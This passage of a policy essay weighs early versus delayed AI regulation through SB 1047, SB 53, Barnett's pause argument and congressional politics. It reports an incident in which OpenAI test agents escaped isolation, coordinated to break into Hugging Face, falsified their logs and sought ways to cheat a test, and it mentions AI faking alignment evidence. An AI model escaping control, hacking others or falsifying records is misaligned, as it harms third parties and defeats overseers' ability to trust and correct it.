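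Who a rule helped or burdened seems to matter at least as much. The biologists who had to follow the NIH guidelines also advised on them and ran the experiments that showed the guidelines were too strict. GM crops had few such advocates in Europe. The crops mainly saved farmers money, so shoppers noticed little benefit, while supermarkets and organic farmers could sell food as GM-free, and politicians who opposed the crops were popular. With AI, by contrast, some of the world's richest companies bear the costs of regulation, while a person whom a program unfairly turns down for a job may never learn of it. Laws like Colorado's are therefore more likely to disappear early than to last too long, at least until auditors, agencies or established firms come to depend on them.

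Review dates helped less than their advocates might hope. The EU's duty to review its list of banned AI uses probably made it easier to add two more. But permission to plant the GM maize that European farmers grow came up for renewal in 2007, and for more than a decade the authorities neither renewed nor refused it. Farmers kept planting under the old permission. On the day Polis signed the new AI law, he also signed one that makes Colorado's agencies review their rules every five years, CBS News reported, but five years is a long time in AI.

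A delayed start had a larger effect than any review clause. The EU and Colorado both left long intervals before their main duties began, and opponents used the time to get those duties postponed or replaced. Legislators therefore made that decision without seeing how the rules worked in practice. The sunrise clause that Dickinson and Frazier recommend might work better if a small part of the law, such as record-keeping for a few large companies, took effect first, so that legislators would have some evidence when they reconsidered the law.

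Early AI rules could still lock in errors. The oldest AI rule here is four years old, and the EU's GM policy would also have looked correctable at that age. The cases include no AI rule that stayed in place because it was sound, so they provide little evidence of how often early rules fail.

### Reversals that may have been the mistake

Dropping a rule quickly is a sign of learning only if its makers dropped it because of something they learned, which is doubtful in Colorado's case. The privacy group EPIC, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, objects that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Applicants can learn from a notice that a program helped to reject them, but not that it rejects women or older people more often. An impact assessment might have revealed this before anyone was harmed. EPIC's opponents can answer that small employers would have struggled to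 carry out such assessments and that Colorado's existing discrimination law still applies. The state could have tested both claims by keeping the assessments for large companies.

The US government may have lost something similar when President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The order did little to restrain companies, and the reports it required would have told officials about models that were then still in training. Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt this kind of process rule quickly. A president who thought the reporting threshold was badly chosen could have changed it and kept the reports.

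Companies also learn to expect reversals. A firm that prepared early for the EU's high-risk duties spent money to meet a deadline that was then postponed, while a competitor that did nothing gained 16 months. The next time a legislature sets a date, more firms will wait, and if few are ready, the legislature will again have a good reason to postpone. Kydland and Prescott's builders in the flood plain behave in the same way. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause shows that companies' own commitments can also be reversed. Much of the AI record so far fits this pattern of reversal better than it fits the fear of lock-in, which weakens one of the main arguments for delay. But it also suggests that governments find it hard to make the firm decision that some people want.

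### A pause that nobody ends

A halt to AI development would do the most harm of any early rule if it were a mistake, so it is the hardest test of whether governments can correct themselves. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but he worried that people might ask for a brief pause and get an indefinite one.

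He described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could impose a temporary pause and keep extending it. Or they could regulate so strictly that development stopped in practice. He thinks this has roughly happened to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

Barnett gave several reasons why a temporary pause might be extended by default:

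- Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, particularly if the fear is that it will hide its intentions. If companies have to prove it before the pause ends, they might need decades.
- Computing power would build up during a pause, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors also expect. Capabilities might then jump once it ended, so governments would be afraid to end it. The fear would grow with every year of the pause.
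- Other groups would find reasons to keep it, such as workers who fear for their jobs.

Barnett also thought a long pause would become harder to enforce. He used an estimate that about 10^24 operations, which then cost around $1 million, could eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. The price of computation has halved every two to three years. If an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase after about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten this, and Barnett cited an estimate that in computer vision they had halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued, the increase would be canceled in about two years. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a world government with the powers of a police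 state.

This argument contains a tension, because if only a police state could keep a pause going for decades, a pause without one will probably end, and the danger of an indefinite pause is smaller. One commenter, Zach, similarly replied that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted global totalitarianism, and that most of the benefit of arguing for a pause comes from outcomes other than an indefinite one. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so such a government is not far-fetched. He also distrusted campaigning for something bad in the hope of getting something better. His argument is stronger over a shorter period, because the few countries that control the production of advanced chips might keep a pause going for ten or twenty years without a world government, which would meet his definition.

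His historical examples are mixed. Among the moratoriums that ended quickly, he lists the one on recombinant DNA and the US government's pause on funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but that pause lasted three years. His main example of an extended pause is Germany, which ordered a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and went on to close all its reactors. But Germany had already decided in 2002 to give up nuclear power and had only postponed the closures in 2010, so the moratorium returned it to an earlier plan. He also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which governments later made law. But that moratorium had already ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. The 1963 treaty then banned tests above ground and under water but allowed them underground.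 Few people regret that treaty, so a ban that lasts indefinitely may do so because it is a good one.

The participant who wrote the debate's opening essay replied that hardly anyone in the debate wanted to stop everything for a fixed period. Safety research would continue, and regulators could permit particular kinds of system once experts judged them safe. He compared refusing regulators this power to refusing to build a stop button because it might never be needed, and thought people would be unable to build it later. Barnett objected that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all, and that tens of thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for one. The two were partly discussing different policies. A permit system lets the pause end for each new model that passes the test, but if none can pass, it becomes the third kind of indefinite pause on Barnett's list.

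How much the risk of permanence should count depends on what people expect from each kind of pause. Let $B$ be the net benefit of a pause that ends on time, $L$ the net loss from one that does not, and $q$ the chance that a temporary pause becomes indefinite. Asking for a temporary pause is then worthwhile if

$$B>\frac{q}{1-q}\,L.$$

If $q$ is 10%, the benefit has to be at least a ninth of the possible loss. If $q$ is 50%, it has to be at least as large as the loss. Barnett thought $L$ was large because a long delay would deny people alive today the cures and wealth that AI could bring, and because he was not convinced that AI would be catastrophic. He pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality well, and he expected companies to train later systems to be kind. One reader thought a pause of decades would be worth it even for a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was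 safe. For someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, an indefinite pause is better than none, so $L$ is negative and the risk that a pause will last is no reason to oppose it. So most of the disagreement about whether a pause could be ended is about whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

People who want only a temporary pause can still influence $q$. They can write an expiry date into the law, or lift the limit in steps, such as by allowing training runs twice as large every six months, which would reduce the jump that Barnett feared. They can also specify evidence for ending the pause that companies could produce, since the NIH was able to relax its rules only after researchers had found experiments that could settle the question. This last option is the hardest for AI. If an AI system can fake the record of success in alignment that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires, people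 who fear deception will never have enough evidence to agree that the halt can end.

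## What governments learned and lost by waiting

From 2023 to December 2026, the US Congress often discussed binding rules for frontier models but passed none. This record is a partial test of whether governments learn more than they lose by waiting. We can't observe how those years would have gone under an early law, but California nearly adopted a strict law in 2024 and adopted a milder one in 2025, so we can see some of what an extra year changed.

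### From the Senate forums to a veto

The nine closed forums that Kak and Myers West called a stalling tactic took place in the autumn of 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited the heads of the largest technology companies to the first one and asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. He said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand, but the forums produced no procedure for deciding how the government should act. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left regulation to the ordinary committees. It set no date for a bill and did not specify any finding that would require the committees to write one.

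California's legislature moved faster. SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits, build in a way to shut down their models, and face clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Several of those developers fought it. Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress also opposed it, an unusual intervention in a state bill.

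Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He feared it would curtail innovation that served the public. He also objected that it singled out the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

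### The moratorium that failed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that could have stopped California from trying again, because it would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out that Republicans controlled both chambers at the time. The law firm adds that the senators agreed that suppressing state law was not the answer at that point, but had not agreed on AI policy more broadly. Supporters of preemption tried again with that year's defence bill and failed.

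The vote was probably the most useful thing Congress did for anyone who wanted to keep options open, because the Senate's refusal allowed California to act while Congress waited.

### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after his veto. The two measures compare as follows:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
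| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Means of shutting a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Not restricted |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some cases in which a model acted on its own | Usually within 15 days, and in most categories only if someone has been hurt |

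SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Some of the narrowing followed the academics' advice, but Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Both explanations are probably true. The year of waiting produced a law that Anthropic supported and Newsom was willing to sign, and New York and Illinois soon had similar ones.

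The law requires large developers to periodically send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page of the state's emergency services office. These summaries matter because companies may automate their research with models they have not released. But the summaries are confidential, and the law also exempts incident reports from public records requests. Officials may learn from these documents, while outside researchers can learn only from what the state chooses or is required to publish.

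### A warning that had not come true by 2025

Many people who wanted early rules feared that AI would help amateurs make biological weapons. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI systems might supply the missing knowledge and let many more people carry out a large attack.

Hong and co-authors published the best available test of this fear in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned each novice to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI models of mid-2025. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, the study's main measure, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

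The result is only somewhat reassuring about those models. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence, so a trial this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and co-authors pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI companies had also released stronger models by the time the study was published.

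Waiting for this evidence would have helped a legislature judge whether a model that scored high on biology tests could help an untrained person do lab work. In 2023 a senator could only guess, but a measurement two years later suggested a wide gap between test scores and practical help.

### How failed warnings weaken later ones

If a predicted danger does not appear, people reasonably trust the next warning less. Suppose a senator thinks an expert is equally likely to be a good judge, whose warnings come true 80% of the time, or an alarmist, whose warnings come true 20% of the time. The senator should then give the expert's first warning a 50% chance of coming true. If it doesn't come true, the senator should lower the chance that the expert is a good judge to 20%, and give the second warning a 32% chance of coming true. If the second doesn't come true either, the senator should give the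 third about a 24% chance.

Several early efforts to limit AI may have been premature. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Koh and Sanguanmoo described the 2023 call for a six-month pause as premature. Anyone campaigning for a law before the danger is visible has to accept the risk that it will also prove premature.

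But the senator's calculation assumes that each warning is independent and that AI models stay the same, when in fact they improve between warnings. A prediction that fails for the models of 2025 may come true for those of 2027. The trial also took place at the very start of the period Amodei had named. Anthropic had applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and if such measures prevent an attack, a correct warning can look mistaken.

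People who issue warnings can protect their credibility by saying which models they mean and by when they expect the harm, so that listeners can tell a failed prediction from one that is not yet due. Amodei gave a time frame, which many others did not, but he described a risk without saying what result would have shown him wrong.

### What persuaded Amodei that binding rules were due

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked for transparency first and why he now wanted more. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company could see that AI might become able to produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form these risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. A law written then might have created pointless work and missed the worst dangers.

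His evidence came from Anthropic's own safety policy. He found that a fixed list of requirements for future models was very likely to go wrong, with 95% of the effort spent on requirements that turned out to matter little and some of the biggest risks missing from the list. Like Karnofsky, he thought such mistakes would be much harder for a legislature to correct than for a company, so he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. Anthropic instead helped pass the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping they would reveal the risks well enough for legislators to target them later.

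He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that he thought it threatened banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from autonomous AI not long after, and wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency".

He based his proposal on aviation. Developers would have to let a qualified outsider test any model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, but only from those four dangers. The law would also have to protect companies against political favouritism.

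This is the most careful argument from inside the industry that waiting was right. It holds that companies should first make disclosures, and that governments should learn from them and then regulate what they reveal. But the learning did not go as planned. The evidence Amodei cites came from a product of his own company, and he does not say that any of it came from reports required by the new laws. Anthropic had also not said in advance what finding would show that it was time for binding rules. Amodei estimated that even the policymakers who were now willing to act were at least a year behind the technology.

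He then applied the same reasoning to much stricter measures. Governments might need them if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he did not think they should adopt them prematurely. Five months later he proposed a compulsory waiting period before companies use a new model in their research. By then he considered his June proposals too weak, though no legislature had yet adopted them.

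### The attack on Hugging Face

The month after Amodei's essay, agents OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. They also falsified parts of their activity logs. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for information that would let them cheat on a test. METR, which investigated, thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

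OpenAI says it realised only on 20 July that its agents were responsible, a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. SB 1047 would have required a means of shutting the agents down, but a company can benefit from this only if it knows that it needs to use it.

California's new law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. An official of the state's emergency services office said at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Institute for Law & AI found that three of the law's four kinds of incident clearly did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the institute doubts that the attack met every part of that definition. The original bill, SB 1047, had a broader definition that might have applied.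 It covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophic harm, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had grown. Wiener now says that Newsom should have signed that bill, Pho reports.

The public found out anyway, because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A stricter reporting duty would have added little in this case. It would help with incidents that companies would rather keep quiet, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those there are.

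### The response in Washington and Sacramento

Congress had not passed a binding rule by the 3 November elections, fifteen weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. In mid-September, when the House was about to leave for a recess of nearly two months, some Democrats asked the Speaker to keep it in session until it passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

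Republican Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, for a short bill that would require companies to install an emergency shutdown. He thought this was the only feasible route and that an ordinary AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The Senate blocked the bill, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

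The White House responded with the voluntary accord of 29 September. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia all signed it. It calls for internal and outside auditors to assess safety and leaves room for regulation later, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. President Trump has described the approach as "self-policing". A quick accord may have been worthwhile, since no statute could have been ready in September. But a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, and if Kydland and Prescott are right, it will be weakest when compliance becomes expensive.

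California reacted faster. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, within about two months, how the law could require outside evaluators, independent checks on safety plans, a shutdown mechanism and reports of a wider range of incidents. Earlier in 2026 he had signed two laws that set standards for outside evaluators but do not require companies to use them. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to make it stricter.

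### The reading on which waiting worked

A defender of the delay can point to what legislators have learned since 2024. They now have a measured result on amateur biology, which was less alarming than many had feared. They have also seen a real attack by autonomous agents, which was more alarming than many had expected, and learned that a reporting duty triggered by injury will miss an event that injures nobody. California avoided enacting SB 1047's $100 million threshold a few months before DeepSeek showed how cheaply a leading model could be trained. No disaster on the scale that SB 1047 was meant to prevent has occurred since.

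Waiting also changed people's minds. Ro Khanna was one of the eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. He now co-sponsors the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence and plans his own bill against models that improve themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Companies that fought compulsory audits in 2024 have since promised to admit outside evaluators. The fate of Colorado's first AI act suggests that a law is more likely to survive if those it regulates accept it.

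In two years of waiting, politicians seem to have learned more about whether they needed rules than about which rules to write. Newsom's agencies had to report on outside evaluation and a shutdown mechanism, both of which were in the bill he vetoed. The new proposals differ from the old ones in some ways, especially on loss-of-control incidents and automated research, but the core is much the same. If waiting had mainly taught legislators how to design better rules, we would expect the proposals to have changed more.

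### The reading on which waiting used up the time

If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right, companies will fully automate AI research at the end of 2028, a little over five years after the first Senate forum. More than three of those years will have passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027. If Congress then took a year to pass a statute, and the statute gave developers another year to comply, as the FRONTIER Act would for safety frameworks, the duties would take effect at about the same time as full automation, although they were meant to take effect before it.

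The industry also grew during the wait, and more people came to depend on its growth. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the elections, partly because investors feared that a new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted that spending on data centres would pay off, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

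Supporters of this reading rely on a forecast. If automation takes until 2040, three years of discussion will seem a small loss. They also have no proof that an early law would have worked. Companies might have treated SB 1047's audits as paperwork, as Dickinson and Frazier would expect, and its safety plans might have listed the wrong dangers, as Amodei's did.

The record supports both readings, but for different rules. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt whether anyone could write good standards for deciding which models were safe to release. The case for waiting was much weaker for the process rules that Casper and colleagues wanted governments to adopt quickly, such as incident reports and outside testing. Congress postponed both kinds of rule, so it went without the information those reports and tests would have provided during the years when it said it needed information most.

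In the invented example of a government that waits, the result depended on how likely the government was to find out about a real danger and then act in time. The United States did well at finding out in July 2026, largely because the companies spoke up. It has so far done badly at acting in time, though one episode is too little evidence to predict how it will do next time.

### What the next Congress can pass

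Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined two issues, and many voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Schumer has named protecting people from those bills as a priority for next year. Voters clearly demanded some action on AI, but it is hard to tell from the result which path they want.

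Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto". Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, its supporters would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote, so Congress could well pass a bill but lack the votes to override his veto.

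Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours slowing AI down, thinks a few measures could win the support of 70 or more senators. He names export controls on chips and a duty to protect models from theft, and is less confident about incident reports, whistleblower protection and shutdown mechanisms. Jones Walker thinks standards for controlling AI agents are the easiest subject for a divided government to agree on, because they use the familiar language of cybersecurity, such as lists of which agents are running, limits on their access and records of what they do. The parties have not agreed on the larger questions, including preemption.

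Congress can also attach AI provisions to bills that have to pass every year. In December 2026, its members were considering adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wants the military spending. The head of an advocacy group saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. West may be too confident, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020. But Congress overrode that veto within days, so the method can work even when he refuses to sign.

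Congress also has powers that don't require the president's signature. Committees can call executives to testify under oath and ask what models they are training, with how much computing power, and which safety tests went badly. House Democrats have already asked five companies to report incidents within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. That is much shorter than California's usual 15-day deadline, but so far it is only a request. The Senate can also reject nominees for offices that deal with AI.

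These measures would give officials more information and perhaps a larger lead over China, but they would not settle which path to take. A halt or a compulsory slowdown seems out of reach while Trump opposes it. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Wiblin agrees that overcoming it would probably take an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He expects that voters would then be angry, most legislators would know little about the subject, and the simplest demand, a ban on superintelligence, would win. A firm decision might therefore come suddenly after years of delay. Wiblin advises drafting the legislation now, while people still have time to argue about the details.
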